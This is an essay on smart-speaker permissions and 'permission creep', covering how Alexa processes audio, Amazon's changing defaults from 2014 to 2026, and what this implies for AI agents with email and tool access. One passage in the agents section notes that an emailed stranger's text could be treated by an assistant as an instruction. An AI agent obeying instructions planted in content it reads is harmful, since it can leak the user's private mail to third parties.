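# Always-listening assistants and permission creep: what smart speakers suggest about AI agents

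## How an always-listening assistant works and what its user permits

An always-listening assistant is a device or app that continuously analyses the sound from its microphone so that it can respond to a spoken trigger. Smart speakers are the best-known kind. Amazon has sold Echo speakers, which run its voice assistant Alexa, since 2014, and Google released Google Home in 2016. People bought 147 million smart speakers in 2019, according to *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the privacy regulators of the EU's member states. Most smartphones also have an always-listening assistant.

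Anyone who sets up an always-listening assistant permits a company to record some of what people say at home, keep the recordings, let certain people hear them, and act on what was said. Since 2014, companies have changed the terms of that permission many times, mostly in small steps. This history is relevant to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools and accounts. Their users face similar small requests, such as to let the system remember something, connect an account, or let it act without asking every time. To judge whether a permission has widened, one has to know what it originally covered, and the example of a single spoken question is enough to show that.

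### One question, from the kitchen to the cloud

Amazon's *Alexa Privacy and Data Handling Overview* (2018), a white paper for business customers, gives the example of somebody in a kitchen asking Alexa for the weather in Menlo Park.

The speaker's microphone is on before anyone speaks. A buffer in the speaker's temporary memory holds the latest sound (a few seconds, according to the EDPB), and new sound continuously overwrites the old. Amazon (2019) told US senator Christopher Coons that its speech recognition system does not transcribe this buffer. Software on the speaker only compares the buffer's acoustic patterns with those of the wake word, the word or phrase (such as "Alexa" or "Hey Google") that makes the device start sending audio to the company.

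The software computes a confidence score for the wake word, and the device wakes if the score passes a threshold. A high threshold makes the speaker ignore some people who did say "Alexa", while a low one lets it wake for similar words such as "Alex". According to the EDPB, developers tend to set the threshold on the device rather low so that the speaker almost always responds, and then run a stricter check on the company's servers. This is a sensible way to catch errors, but the second check can only examine audio that has already left the home. If it finds no wake word, Amazon stops processing the audio and ends the stream. The recording may still be saved, and users can find and delete the audio of a "false wake" in their Alexa history, according to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*. The general term for a recording that starts although nobody said the wake word is a false activation.

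In the kitchen, the person has actually said the wake word. The speaker detects it, turns on a blue light and starts streaming audio to Amazon's cloud. The stream includes a fraction of a second of sound from before the wake word and continues until software in the cloud estimates that the person has finished speaking.

The cloud software then turns the audio into several candidate texts, among them "watt is the whether in men lo park", and scores each. Amazon stores the highest-scoring text and shows it to the user in the Alexa app. Another program extracts the intent (weather) and the details (a postcode, today's date), which Amazon also stores for machine learning. Amazon sends these details, but not the voice recording, to a "skill", the equivalent of a phone app, which may belong to an outside developer. The skill returns a forecast, another program converts it to speech, and the speaker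 reads it out. Amazon also keeps the text of the reply. A single short question therefore produces a recording, a transcript, an interpretation and a stored reply, and Amazon says each type of data has its own rules for retention and access.

Audio can also leave the home in other ways. Pressing the action button starts the stream without a wake word, and so does a call. Owners who subscribe to Alexa Emergency Assist can set an Echo to send audio when it detects a smoke alarm. Some speakers can switch on a lamp without an internet connection, but they upload the recording of that request once the connection returns. The microphone button prevents all of these by cutting power to the microphones.

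An assistant can answer a request for the weather forecast without any person hearing it, but people may hear the recording later. The account holder can replay the stored recording, which in a shared home may contain somebody else's voice. Amazon also has employees or contractors listen to, transcribe or label some users' recordings to improve the product. Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* describes the share reviewed as "an extremely small sample". Reviewers may also work from transcripts, as the EDPB points out, so a stranger could still read the words if only the audio is deleted. One feature, Drop In, lets a contact approved by the owner connect to the speaker and hear the room live, after a tone and a light announce the call.

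Nearly all of this account comes from the manufacturer. The EDPB's nine-step description broadly agrees with it, but the regulators wrote that description to apply the law to the technology, and they did not open up the devices and test them.

### What the owner has agreed to

A person registering an Echo sees a welcome screen about cloud processing and must accept Amazon's terms of use to continue, according to the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Defendants’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Those terms also purport to bind everyone else who uses Alexa under the account. The judge did not accept that people are bound merely by using a device someone else bought and registered, but he did hold one man to the terms because his wife had registered a speaker with his authority. Most homes with a speaker have bystanders, people who are recorded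 or affected by the device but did not set it up or accept its terms.

"Permission" is an imprecise word for what the registrant gives, so it helps to split it into five dimensions, which together make up a system's permission scope.

| Dimension | What it settles | Example from Alexa |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | What the system may take in, and when | Follow-Up Mode accepts further requests without a new wake word |
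| Retention | How long the company keeps the data | A user can have recordings deleted after 3 or 18 months |
| Access | Which people and outside firms may hear or read the data | A reviewer checks whether Alexa took "Austin" for "Boston" |
| Use | What the company may do with the data besides answering | Amazon may use shopping requests to improve its product search |
| Action | What the system may do on the user's behalf | Alexa can place an order with the account's default payment method |

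A user can change one dimension of permission without changing the others, which is easy to miss in a settings menu. For example, if a user tells Amazon not to save any voice recordings, Amazon deletes the audio once it has processed each request but keeps the transcripts for 30 days after the last exchange in a conversation. It also keeps records of what Alexa did, and may keep any models it has already trained on the user's data. The setting limits retention a good deal for audio and less for transcripts, and it doesn't change what Alexa is allowed to do.

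Much depends on the default settings, which apply when the user chooses nothing. In the 2023 *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief*, the US government, acting for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), its consumer protection regulator, alleged that Alexa kept recordings and transcripts indefinitely by default. It argued that answering a child's request requires only a few seconds of storage. The limits on how Alexa data can be used are also wide by design. The Washington court noted that the data could benefit any "services" as long as they were Amazon's. Voice purchasing is on by default, and so are some automatic actions, such as switching off the lights when the software infers that everyone has gone out.

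Written rules and actual practice may differ most on who can access recordings. In July 2018 Amazon told business customers that only staff with an approved need could access customer data, and that managers reviewed those permissions at least quarterly. The FTC alleged that from August 2018 to September 2019 some 30,000 employees could open Alexa recordings, and that about half of them had no business reason to. This is an allegation rather than a finding, but a company's policy shows only what its staff were supposed to do.

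### Three ways for a permission to widen

Permission creep is the widening of permission scope in small steps, without a new decision about the whole. It can happen when the company changes a default or its terms, when the user grants more permissions, or when permissions the user granted separately combine into a power that nobody considered. The older scholarly term "function creep" refers to gradual change in what a data system is used for.

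Follow-Up Mode, which keeps the microphone open after Alexa answers, has changed from opt-in to opt-out for people who join Alexa+, the newest version of the assistant. When Senator Coons asked in 2019 whether the mode was on by default, Amazon replied that customers had to enable it in the app. Amazon's FAQ now says that joining Alexa+ turns it on for compatible Echo devices, and that leaving Alexa+ does not turn it off. Amazon can fairly point out that the user chose to join Alexa+, that a light shows when the device is recording, and that one spoken command ends the mode. But a person who wants a more capable assistant may not have considered how long the microphone should stay open after an answer. Amazon warns that Alexa may mistake a remark to somebody else in the room for a follow-up request.

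The permissions a user grants are more visible. In the 2018 version of the system, the ride company Lyft could ask for the address on file for an Echo in order to send a car there, and received it only if the customer said yes. Users also create voice profiles, connect door locks, and link calendars. They choose each of these deliberately for the convenience it brings, and it would be odd to object to any one of them. But users seldom review the permissions they granted earlier.

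Combination is the least familiar route. For example, a user might let an assistant read her email in January because she wants a summary each morning. In June, she might also let it send email because she is tired of answering invitations.

With only the January permission, the assistant could include a letter from her doctor in a summary but could not send it to anyone. The June permission alone would have let it write to anybody, but only with what she told it. Together, the permissions let it forward any message in her mailbox to any address, and she was never asked whether it should be able to. This can go wrong without anyone intending harm. She might ask it to send Anna the details of Thursday's appointment when there are two Annas, or a stranger might send her an email containing text that the assistant treats as an instruction.

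An employer who hires a secretary grants the same two powers, but does so while thinking about the job as a whole. Users of an email assistant approve each permission separately, even though forwarding mail is part of what the assistant is for. Ten permissions require only ten questions, but they form 45 pairs, plus larger combinations. Most of the pairs are harmless, such as weather and timers, which is probably one reason nobody goes through them.

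The example is invented, but existing products have similar features. Alexa+ users can link an email account and ask Alexa to draft and send messages from it. Amazon then stores content from the user's emails, such as contacts and upcoming events, and uses it to provide, improve and personalise its services. Here the user grants both powers in a single step, so she could in principle weigh them together. However, the menu entry for linking the account is called "Email my contacts", which describes only the sending.

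The route matters because each one leaves different evidence. Researchers can find a changed default by comparing dated documents, and can find permissions that users granted in surveys or usage data. A dangerous combination may not appear in any of these sources, so someone has to assemble the combined system and test what it can do.

### From the speaker to the agent

An ordinary voice command involves one request and one response, while an AI agent works in a loop. The model chooses a step, carries it out using software, reads the result, and chooses the next step until the task is finished. An agent asked to find a plumber for Thursday might check a calendar, search for firms, compare times and fill in a booking form.

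This requires tool access, the ability to read from or act through other software, such as email, files, a browser or a payment account. Many agents also have persistent memory, information about a user that the assistant keeps and uses across separate conversations. If someone mentions liking Thai food, Alexa may use that weeks later when they ask for a restaurant. An approval prompt is a request that the user allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it. Smart speakers already have a version of this. By default, a parent must approve each Amazon voice purchase that a child makes through a children's skill. The parent can also change the setting so that these purchases go through without further approval. This is a standing permission, an approval that covers future actions without a new prompt.

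Smart speakers and AI agents are most alike in how their data can be used. Both produce records of what people ask for, and a company can improve its products with those records.

An agent in a browser window does not hear the room, so it poses less risk to visitors than a smart speaker does. But a linked mailbox may contain years of messages from people who never accepted the agent's terms. These people are bystanders too, and they have no indicator light to show them when the agent is reading what they wrote.

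An agent's memory can extend how long a company keeps what users tell it. Even after users delete their recordings and transcripts, Amazon may keep their preferences and the notes they asked Alexa to remember. Skills can also receive more of what users say. In 2018, a weather skill received a place and a time. Under Alexa+, Amazon may give a music skill the user's earlier remarks about snorkelling gear and beach destinations so it can build a better holiday playlist.

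An agent differs most from the speaker of 2014 in the actions it can take. Users can in principle delete a mistaken recording from a server, but they cannot remove a sent Alexa message from the recipient's list, according to Amazon's FAQ. When an agent works in a loop, one misreading also affects the steps that follow. Approval prompts are the obvious safeguard, but on a shared speaker it is unclear whose approval they obtain. Using Alexa requires no sign-in or voice authentication, as the US District Court for the Western District of Washington observed, so someone other than the person who pays can say "yes".

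Smart speakers and AI agents are also merging. Amazon advertises Alexa+ as an assistant that books services, remembers preferences and continues a conversation across browser, phone and speaker. In October 2026, Amazon (2026) said hundreds of millions of customers were using the new Alexa. That month it also began shipping an Echo Studio speaker with a built-in camera. If a user holds up a box of cereal, Alexa can recognise the brand and help to reorder it.

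## Why permissions might widen step by step

Scholars of surveillance and technology law had used the term "function creep" for years, but the law professor Bert-Jaap Koops found in *The concept of function creep* (2021) that none of the hundreds of publications mentioning it each year analysed it. He defines it as a change in a data-processing system's "proper activity" that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore "contestable". People usually want their software to do more over time, so critics of function creep have to explain what is wrong with it, and Koops tries to do that with his definition.

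### When growth counts as creep

A system's "proper activity" is what it ought to do, as opposed to everything it could do. Someone has to decide what is proper, and a smart speaker's maker, its owner and the owner's guests may disagree.

An "imperceptibly transformative" change is a change in kind that looks like a change in degree or, in Koops's terms, one that looks linear but isn't. Follow-Up Mode may be an example. It keeps the microphone open for a few seconds after an answer, which seems like slightly more of the same listening. But it also removes the rule that somebody must say the wake word or press a button before each request, and that rule helped people in the room know when the speaker would record.

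The term "function creep" is pejorative, but on this definition it implies only that the change is contestable, not that it is wrong. People have reason to argue about the change and have not yet had the chance. Koops also uses this lack of debate to distinguish creep from ordinary innovation, since both can change the kind of thing a system does. According to his summary for Tilburg University's *TILT seminar*, creep causes concern partly because people have not sufficiently recognized that the change is transformative, and so have not discussed it.

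The same feature can therefore be innovation or creep, depending on how a company introduces it. Amazon advertised Alexa+ as a new kind of assistant, so customers could consider whether they wanted one that books services. The Follow-Up Mode default that came with it is a better candidate for creep, but even this is arguable because Amazon's FAQ discloses it.

Some scholars doubt that the line exists. In *Function creep*, Prins (2011) calls creep an inherent feature of innovation. In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, Kornweitz argues that developers build algorithmic systems to be repurposed, and that treating each new use as an exception hides the question of who set the purpose. The example he gives that is hardest for Koops to explain is the World Food Programme's partnership with Palantir, an American data analytics and defence company. Red Crescent workers in Syria feared reprisals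 because the partnership made it look as if they might be supplying data to US agencies. Palantir had no access to personal data and the system's processing had not changed, so the danger came entirely from what people thought the system could now do.

*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) argues that function creep describes systems that take on more functions, but misses systems that drift in one direction while their official purpose stays the same. Amazon, for example, could keep recordings for longer or let more reviewers hear them without changing its stated purpose of improving Alexa. Permission creep covers such cases because retention and access are separate dimensions of permission. It is also easier to check, because one can find out whether a company ever asked the user to approve the whole set of permissions again. Whether a change was imperceptible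 depends on who was looking.

### Why people agree, or do nothing

The best-known experiments on small requests are in *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966). The psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser telephoned housewives in California and asked them to let five or six men spend two hours in the house, listing the household products they found. About 22% of the women who had not been contacted before agreed. The figure was 53% among women who had answered a few questions about soap three days earlier, and 33% among those who had agreed to answer the questions but were never asked them.

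In the second experiment, the large request was to put an ugly "Drive Carefully" billboard in the front garden. Only 17% of people agreed without an earlier request, but 76% agreed if the researchers had first asked them to display a small sign about safe driving. Almost half agreed even when the first request was to sign a petition on a different subject. Freedman and Fraser suggested that this foot-in-the-door effect occurs because people who grant a small request begin to see themselves as the kind of person who does such things.

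The foot-in-the-door effect, in which agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one, has held up within limits. *Influences of past moral behavior* (2024) pooled 217 results from 31,242 people to see whether one good act leads to another. This happened reliably only in foot-in-the-door studies with prosocial requests, where the effect was 0.44 standard deviations. A request to link a calendar is different because agreeing mainly benefits the user. The effect may carry over to software that asks for permissions, but these studies give no direct evidence that it does.

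Defaults have stronger evidence behind them, and they affect even people who never actively agree to anything. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets, with 73,675 participants in total, that each compared opt-in and opt-out versions of the same choice. On average, the opt-out version raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the studies with a yes-or-no choice, this came to about 27 percentage points. A check for whether unpublished null results had inflated the estimate found that any missing studies probably had larger effects.

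If that average applied to smart speakers, a company that changed a setting from opt-in to opt-out would leave about a quarter of its users with a permission they would not otherwise have given. But the effect of any one setting could be very different from the average. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive, ten were not statistically significant and two showed the opposite effect, and 98% of the variation among them was beyond what chance would produce. Defaults had more effect in consumer decisions, and when people took them as a recommendation or as the status quo. Speaker settings plausibly meet all of these conditions.

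In the four experiments of *The Limits of Defaults* (2021), the advantage of a default was trivial or absent when people had longer to decide. But extra time can help an owner only if she knows there is a decision to make. An experiment normally presents the choice to its participants, while a company that changes a setting deep in an app may never present it to the owner.

A strong default effect doesn't show that the default goes against people's wishes. *The Limits of Defaults* describes an organ donation experiment in which 82% of participants chose to donate under an opt-out default, 42% under an opt-in default, and 79% when they had to choose without a default. The opt-in default moved people away from what they would otherwise have picked. To learn which default distorts the choice about saving voice recordings, a study would also need a group that had to choose without a default.

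### Why steps are easy to ignore and hard to undo

Koops lists ratchet effects as closely related to function creep. A ratchet turns in one direction and can't turn back. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs applied the idea to the US government, which grew during wars and depressions and shrank afterwards, but not to its former size.

Swedish surveillance law shows how a narrow permission can help justify a wider one. Markus Naarttijärvi's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes an act from the early 1970s that let police tap the phones of suspected members of terrorist organisations whom Sweden wanted to deport but could not. It usually affected no more than three people a year, and legislators accepted it only as an exception. In the late 1980s, after the murder of prime minister Olof Palme, official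 committees considered similar powers over other people and rejected them. After the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the bombings in Madrid and London, parliament passed a wider law in 2007, and the government defended it by citing the old exception as a precedent.

The exception therefore made the later step easier to justify. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* treats this as the normal form of a slippery slope, because actions in law and policy usually need a justification and an earlier step can help provide one. But the Swedish limit held for more than thirty years, and it took a series of terrorist attacks to break it.

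Naarttijärvi also describes what he calls safeguard rollbacks, in which a power keeps largely the same purpose but its limits weaken. After a public outcry in 2008, the Swedish government barred the police and the security service from directing the interception of internet cables. They gained that power in 2013, on condition that they received no intelligence about matters in ongoing criminal investigations. In 2019 the government dropped the condition as impractical. Safeguards on phone records, however, became stronger when a ruling by the EU's top court led Sweden to transfer the power to authorise their collection from the police to prosecutors.

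In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the American law professor Eugene Volokh (2003) counts as a slippery slope any case in which decision A, which you might like, materially raises the chance that others will bring about B, which you oppose. With a smart speaker, A might be buying the device and B a change that its maker introduces three years later.

One of Volokh's answers is that small changes escape resistance. *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes (Reposted)*, an instalment of the article on his blog, begins with the frog that supposedly stays in slowly heated water. People have limited time, so they sensibly spend it on large questions and leave small ones to institutions they trust. Journalists prefer a new story to the sixth or seventh step of an old one. People who fight a small change also look like extremists. A smart speaker's owner has the same reasons to accept small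 changes. It would be odd to spend an evening on one changed setting, and anyone who objects to it will seem fussy.

Volokh supports this with hypothetical cases and examples but does not measure how often it happens. He also describes how small steps can be harder than one large one. If some people resist every tax rise, a government may find it easier to raise the rate from 20% to 40% at once than in ten steps of two points. Privacy campaigners could likewise make gradual change harder for a technology company, since each small change gives them another occasion to complain.

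His leading example is the claim that gun registration leads to confiscation. He lists six ways it might, and calls only two of them fairly plausible in that case, neither of which depends on inattention. A register makes confiscation cheaper, because the police know where to look, and it may give them legal grounds for a search. The first of these fits speakers well. Once there is a connected microphone in the kitchen, its maker can add a new use through a software update at little cost, even if the owner is paying full attention.

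### Four hypotheses

These mechanisms do not all lead to the same history. At least four patterns are possible, and each would leave different traces.

The ratchet hypothesis is that scope widens and never narrows. If this is taken literally, a single lasting reduction on any of the five dimensions refutes it, and the Swedish transfer of power to prosecutors shows that such reductions happen elsewhere. The Danish police DNA database is also evidence against an automatic ratchet. *Reassembling surveillance creep* (Bøge and Lauritsen, 2017) describes an EU plan to link national databases by August 2011. Some countries had no database, profiles did not match across borders, and much of the software was incompatible. Five years after the deadline, the network was only partly working. A more cautious hypothesis is that companies never narrow permissions unless somebody forces them to. Evidence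 against that version would be a company that narrowed a default for its existing users, without pressure, and kept it that way. A new privacy option that stays off until the user finds it would be much weaker evidence.

According to the exposure hypothesis, scope widens until journalists, researchers or regulators reveal something, then retreats partway, and widens again with the next product. The Swedish cable law followed roughly this course over eleven years, with an outcry, a limit, and then the removal of the limit. A scandal with no retreat, a retreat with no scandal, or a retreat that the company carried over into its next product would count against the hypothesis. Amazon and Google release products so often that some widening will follow any retreat, so the later widening supports the hypothesis only if it is on the same dimension as the retreat. For example, a company that cuts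 back human review and then adds shopping features has not shown evidence of a cycle.

A more innocent explanation is that permissions widen because new features need them. An assistant cannot send email without access to an email account. The Danish DNA database partly supports this explanation. Parliament set it up in 2000 for crimes such as homicide, sexual assault and arson, and the police could not register known burglars. Then a new laboratory technique made it possible to get a DNA profile from the saliva on a cigarette butt, and the police on the island of Bornholm began to collect butts and soft-drink bottles from burglaries. Four years later, unidentified burglary traces outnumbered all other profiles combined, and in 2005 parliament changed the law to fit. This expansion required the technique, but also a loophole that allowed unidentified traces into the database and a police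 force facing a burglary problem.

Permissions sometimes widen without any change in technology. American prescription databases began as tools for prescribers, and in many states they now serve criminal investigators as well. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* observes that the data stayed the same throughout. For speakers, the test of the feature hypothesis is whether a feature would stop working if the user refused the permission. A permission that no feature needs counts against the hypothesis, and so does one that outlives its feature. Follow-Up Mode seems to be an example of the second kind, because it stays on after a user leaves Alexa+. However, "need" can be interpreted broadly. A company can say that it needs recordings to improve speech recognition, which is true in a sense, but a user could get an answer to her question without contributing recordings for that purpose.

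According to the trust hypothesis, users widen an assistant's permissions when it works well and narrow them when it makes mistakes. A user might let it set timers, find that it works, let it order groceries, and take that permission back after it gets an order badly wrong. Rising permissions alone cannot confirm this hypothesis, because the foot-in-the-door effect, habituation to approval prompts, or resignation would produce the same rise. Users' responses to errors are more informative. If they notice serious mistakes and leave their permissions unchanged, that counts against it. The hypothesis also fails where people grant the widest permissions on the first day, before they have any experience with the assistant, and it cannot explain a change that reaches users who never opened the settings.

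The hypotheses offer competing explanations for any one dimension, but different ones may hold for different dimensions. Trust could well determine what users let an assistant do, because they can see what it does on their behalf. But they cannot see who listens to a recording, so a leak may be the only thing that prompts a change in access.

### From acceptable steps to an acceptable whole

Suppose a company did ask at every step, and the user said yes each time. It seems to follow that she accepts the result. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

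1. The user agreed to every step.
2. Her agreement shows that she found the situation after the step at least as good as the one before it.
3. In judging each step she took account of all the permissions already in place.
4. Her standards stayed the same throughout.

If all four are true, the conclusion follows. V(0) is how good the user finds her situation at the start, and V(n) is how good she finds it after n steps. If each step leaves V at least as high as before, then V(n) is at least as high as V(0), however many steps there are and however far the last is from the first. So the fact that the user ended up far from where she began is not, by itself, an objection to the company.

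Anyone who objects to this argument has to reject one of its premises. The first, that people agreed to each step, is often false, because a company that changes a default setting hasn't asked its users, and bystanders haven't agreed to any of the steps.

When she was really asked, her "yes" shows that she preferred the step to the alternatives on offer, which is less than the second premise requires. Someone choosing a first speaker can walk out of the shop, but someone who has one in every room, connected to the lights and the door lock, may accept new terms because leaving has become expensive. The new terms can then be worse than the old ones but still better than starting again. Wording also affects whether people agree. *The Effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique* pooled 52 experiments with 19,528 people and found that adding "But you are free to accept or refuse" to a request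 made people more likely to comply, by 0.44 standard deviations. Their agreement is still some evidence of what they want, and some may have agreed because the reminder reassured them. But a high acceptance rate on a politely worded screen is weaker evidence than it appears.

Small steps matter mainly because of the third premise. Suppose a user ignores any loss of privacy smaller than 2, on some scale of her own. A company offers her ten features in turn, each with a benefit of 1 and a privacy loss of 1.5. She accepts all ten because each time she sees the benefit and ignores the loss. Her total benefit is 10 and her total loss is 15. If the company had offered all ten together, she would have noticed the loss and refused. Combinations such as reading and sending email add a further loss. She would have to count it when she grants the second permission, and the request is unlikely to mention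 it.

Volokh calls a slope "attitude-altering" when the first decision changes how people judge the next. After a year with an open microphone, a user may find it normal and so approve things she would once have refused. Her earlier judgement isn't obviously better, since many people were nervous about paying online and then learned that it mostly works. But the company can no longer say that she would have accepted the speaker's current permissions when she bought it.

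A defender of stepwise consent can grant most of this and reply that asking for every permission at once is worse. People can't judge a full set of features that doesn't exist yet. A company that asked in 2014 for permission to do everything its assistant might do in 2026 would have had to write a long, vague document, and customers would have accepted it unread. Small steps let people learn from experience what a feature is worth. Refusing them can also mean losing a good change for fear of a bad one that might follow, which Volokh calls the slippery slope inefficiency.

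This is a good defence where users can see what goes wrong and can undo it. A person who lets an assistant buy groceries can judge that decision when the delivery arrives, and can withdraw the permission the same day. The defence is much weaker for the retention of recordings and access to them. An owner can't learn from daily use that a company still has a recording from four years ago, or that a contractor has played it, so another year with the speaker doesn't help her judge whether she was right to agree.

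Volokh's remedy for the inefficiency is a firm limit further down the slope. He suggests that a secure constitutional right can free people to vote for small burdens on it, because they need not fear large ones. The button that cuts power to an Echo's microphones works somewhat like this, since a cautious owner can try a new listening feature and still be sure she can stop the device from listening. No comparable switch exists for recordings that have already left the house. For changes that affect those recordings, Koops's advice, as Kornweitz reports it, is to assess regularly how a system is functioning and to make those who run it argue that any change fits its purpose. A company could run a similar check with its users by showing them every permission they have given, including the combinations that matter, and asking whether they would agree to all of it today.

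## How settings and features changed from 2014 to 2026

Amazon changed Alexa's permission scope at least sixteen times between 2018 and October 2026. This section lists those changes and their dates to test these hypotheses. A change is a widening if it lets the system do more on one of the five dimensions, and a narrowing if it lets the system do less. Either kind is opt-in if it affects only the users who choose it, so a privacy setting that is off by default is an opt-in narrowing.

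### New powers and new privacy settings, 2014 to 2021

The FTC's complaint alleges that Amazon kept Alexa recordings indefinitely by default. If so, Alexa already had the broadest possible permission to retain them, and any later change to that permission could only narrow it.

The settings that let users limit Amazon's use of their recordings came in 2019 and 2020. According to Engadget, Amazon first let users delete their whole voice history with one command, then let them refuse human review in August 2019. That year it also added automatic deletion after 3 or 18 months, and in 2020 it added an option to delete each recording as soon as Alexa had processed it. GeekWire described the review setting as a response to a public backlash, which fits the exposure hypothesis. But these settings help only the people who find them. Amazon's current FAQ still presents every time limit on recordings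 as optional, so the default has apparently not changed.

In the same period, Amazon expanded the range of sounds Alexa listens for. Alexa Guard makes a speaker respond to breaking glass, smoke alarms and carbon monoxide alarms, so sounds not meant for Alexa can trigger it. Amazon released it to all US Echo owners on 14 May 2019, after trials that began the previous September, according to CE Pro's *Amazon Alexa Guard Sound-Detection Turns Echo into Smart Security System* (2019). MacRumors' *'Alexa Guard' Security Feature Rolls Out to Amazon Echo Devices* (2019) reported that owners had to say "Alexa, I'm leaving" to start it, so this wider capture was opt-in.

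A Guard alert also included a Drop In button that let the owner listen to the room from a phone, according to USA Today's *Alexa can now listen for alarms* (2019). The button could help an owner on holiday check on a broken window, but it would also let them listen in on a cleaner who had dropped a glass. The feature is still available in Alexa Emergency Assist, where alerts are off by default and include a recording of the sound. In its *Sound Detection FAQs*, Amazon recommends having at least one Echo in every room so that the speakers can detect alarms.

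In 2018, Amazon announced Hunches, an Alexa feature that looks for patterns in how a household uses its lights and other connected devices. At first Alexa only told people what it had detected, such as kitchen lights still on at bedtime. In September 2020, Amazon told device makers in *Coming Soon* (2020) that Alexa would be able to act on a hunch without asking. US users began to get this option on 25 January 2021, according to Pocket-lint. Suggestions were on by default, but users had to turn on automatic actions and choose which hunches Alexa could act on.

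In *Now Available*, Grossman (2020) told makers of lights, plugs and switches that they did not have to change anything, because Alexa could use the connection it already had. A person who had bought a bulb to switch on by voice could later agree to let Alexa switch it off without a command, and would not need a new bulb.

The consent requirement may since have loosened, because some automatic actions now run by default. However, Amazon's *Turn Hunches for Your Smart Home Devices On or Off* still describes automatic actions as something the user sets up. Amazon dates neither description, so the ledger omits this possible change.

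Sidewalk is the clearest early case of a company expanding what its devices do by default and leaving owners to opt out. The network uses customers' Echo speakers and Ring cameras to share a little of their owners' internet connections with other devices nearby. If your neighbour's broadband fails, his camera may be able to stay online through your speaker. Amazon announced Sidewalk in September 2019 and switched it on in the US on 8 June 2021, according to *Echo and Ring Owners Need to Opt Out* (Wolpin, 2021). gHacks reported that each device shares at most 80 kilobits per second, and each account at most 500 megabytes a month. CNN reported that a separate setting, which helps people find lost trackers through the network, was off by default.

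In 2020, Amazon told Echo owners that Sidewalk would be on by default, and they could opt out before it started, Engadget reported at the time. That was much better than letting them find out afterwards. But the feature hypothesis explains this default poorly, because an Echo can play music and answer questions without Sidewalk. The permission is needed for the network itself, which would be useless if it began with hardly anyone in it. That is a real argument for making Sidewalk opt-out, although it is based on what the network needs and takes little account of what each owner wants.

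Sidewalk also fits the five dimensions poorly, since they mostly describe what happens to a user's speech and data. The ledger lists it under action because the speaker uses its owner's connection, though largely for other people.

### The end of "Do Not Send Voice Recordings"

On 28 September 2021, Amazon announced the only new limit on data collection that kept recordings from leaving the house. A chip in some newer devices let them recognise speech themselves and then delete the audio. SlashGear's *Amazon Skips The Cloud With Local Alexa Processing* reported that the feature was for US customers only. CCStartup (2021) understood that it would be opt-in and noted that people who didn't look through their settings would not benefit.

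The setting, which became known as "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", kept the audio of ordinary requests at home, including the person's voice and anything else the microphone picked up in the room. Amazon still received the text of each request, as TWiT's *Amazon Quietly Ending Voice Recording Privacy Feature on Select Echo Devices* explained. Alexa also still sent audio when someone made a call, sent a message or used Guard. Users who turned the setting on lost live translation and a few other features.

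Reports agree that three devices could do this processing, but they disagree about which three. SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out* lists the fourth-generation Echo Dot, the Echo Show 10 and the Echo Show 15. Amazon's help page, quoted in *Alexa Removing “Do Not Send Voice Recordings” Feature*, lists the fourth-generation Echo instead of the Dot. The help page is probably right, because the first reports in 2021 also named the Echo. The page may also explain the mix-up, since the Dot and five other models could use the setting if they shared a home network with one of the three devices.

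In March 2025, Amazon emailed the people who used the setting to say that it would end on 28 March because Amazon was expanding Alexa with generative AI features that rely on cloud processing. On that date, Amazon automatically switched these users to "Don't save recordings", which deletes audio only after the cloud has processed it. *Do You Hear What I Hear?* (Jackson, 2025) reports that Amazon would also delete any recordings it had saved from them earlier. Amazon therefore collected more audio from these users but still kept it for the shortest time it offers.

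Under the replacement, Voice ID, which lets Alexa recognise who is speaking, does not work for people who save no recordings, TechSpot reported. A parent who wants Alexa to tell her apart from her children has to let Amazon keep recordings. Amazon warns that even automatic deletion after 18 months may eventually stop Voice ID from working, because it can remove the recordings Alexa used to learn the voice. The Conversation (2025) counted this as a second privacy feature that Amazon had disabled. The ledger does not count it separately, because users can still choose to save nothing.

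Amazon said that fewer than 0.03% of customers used "Do Not Send Voice Recordings". But that is a share of all customers, most of whom may have had no way to use the setting. If one customer in a hundred had the right device, lived in the US and used Alexa in English, the share among people who could have used it would be up to 3%. That is still low, but the setting was off by default and disabled other features. The figure counts only people who found the setting and accepted losing those features, so it can't be used to tell how many would have kept their audio at home if that had been the default.

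Amazon's explanation is also only partly convincing. The large language models behind the new Alexa may well be too big for a kitchen speaker, but the old Alexa had worked with local processing for years, and Amazon withdrew the setting even from people who wanted to keep the old version. By the test for the feature hypothesis, the permission was necessary for Alexa+ but not for setting a timer. Perhaps the real reason was an understandable business one, that Amazon didn't want to maintain a second system for so few users.

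### Alexa+ moves from invitation to default

Amazon announced Alexa+ in February 2025 and began releasing it the next month. The update gave Alexa permission to do more, and by July a reviewer for Fortune (2025) was testing it for booking Uber rides and restaurant tables. Amazon made it opt-in at first, although buyers of the latest Echo devices received access automatically, according to Consumer Reports.

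Then Amazon changed the default for Prime members, the subscribers to its delivery and video service. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported on 30 December that emails told them the upgrade to Alexa+ "won't require any action from you". Android Authority (2026) dates the start of the automatic upgrades to mid-January, so Amazon probably upgraded members in batches. Some people found out only when Alexa started to behave differently, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Starts Auto-Upgrading Prime Members to Alexa+ Without Warning*.

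Users can leave Alexa+ by saying "End Alexa+", and household members other than the account holder can do this without cancelling the subscription. But Follow-Up Mode stays on, according to Amazon's *Cancel Your Alexa+ Subscription*.

The change to Follow-Up Mode looks worse now that Amazon enrolls some customers in Alexa+ itself. If enrolling them also changes the mode, some people got both the assistant and the longer listening without choosing either.

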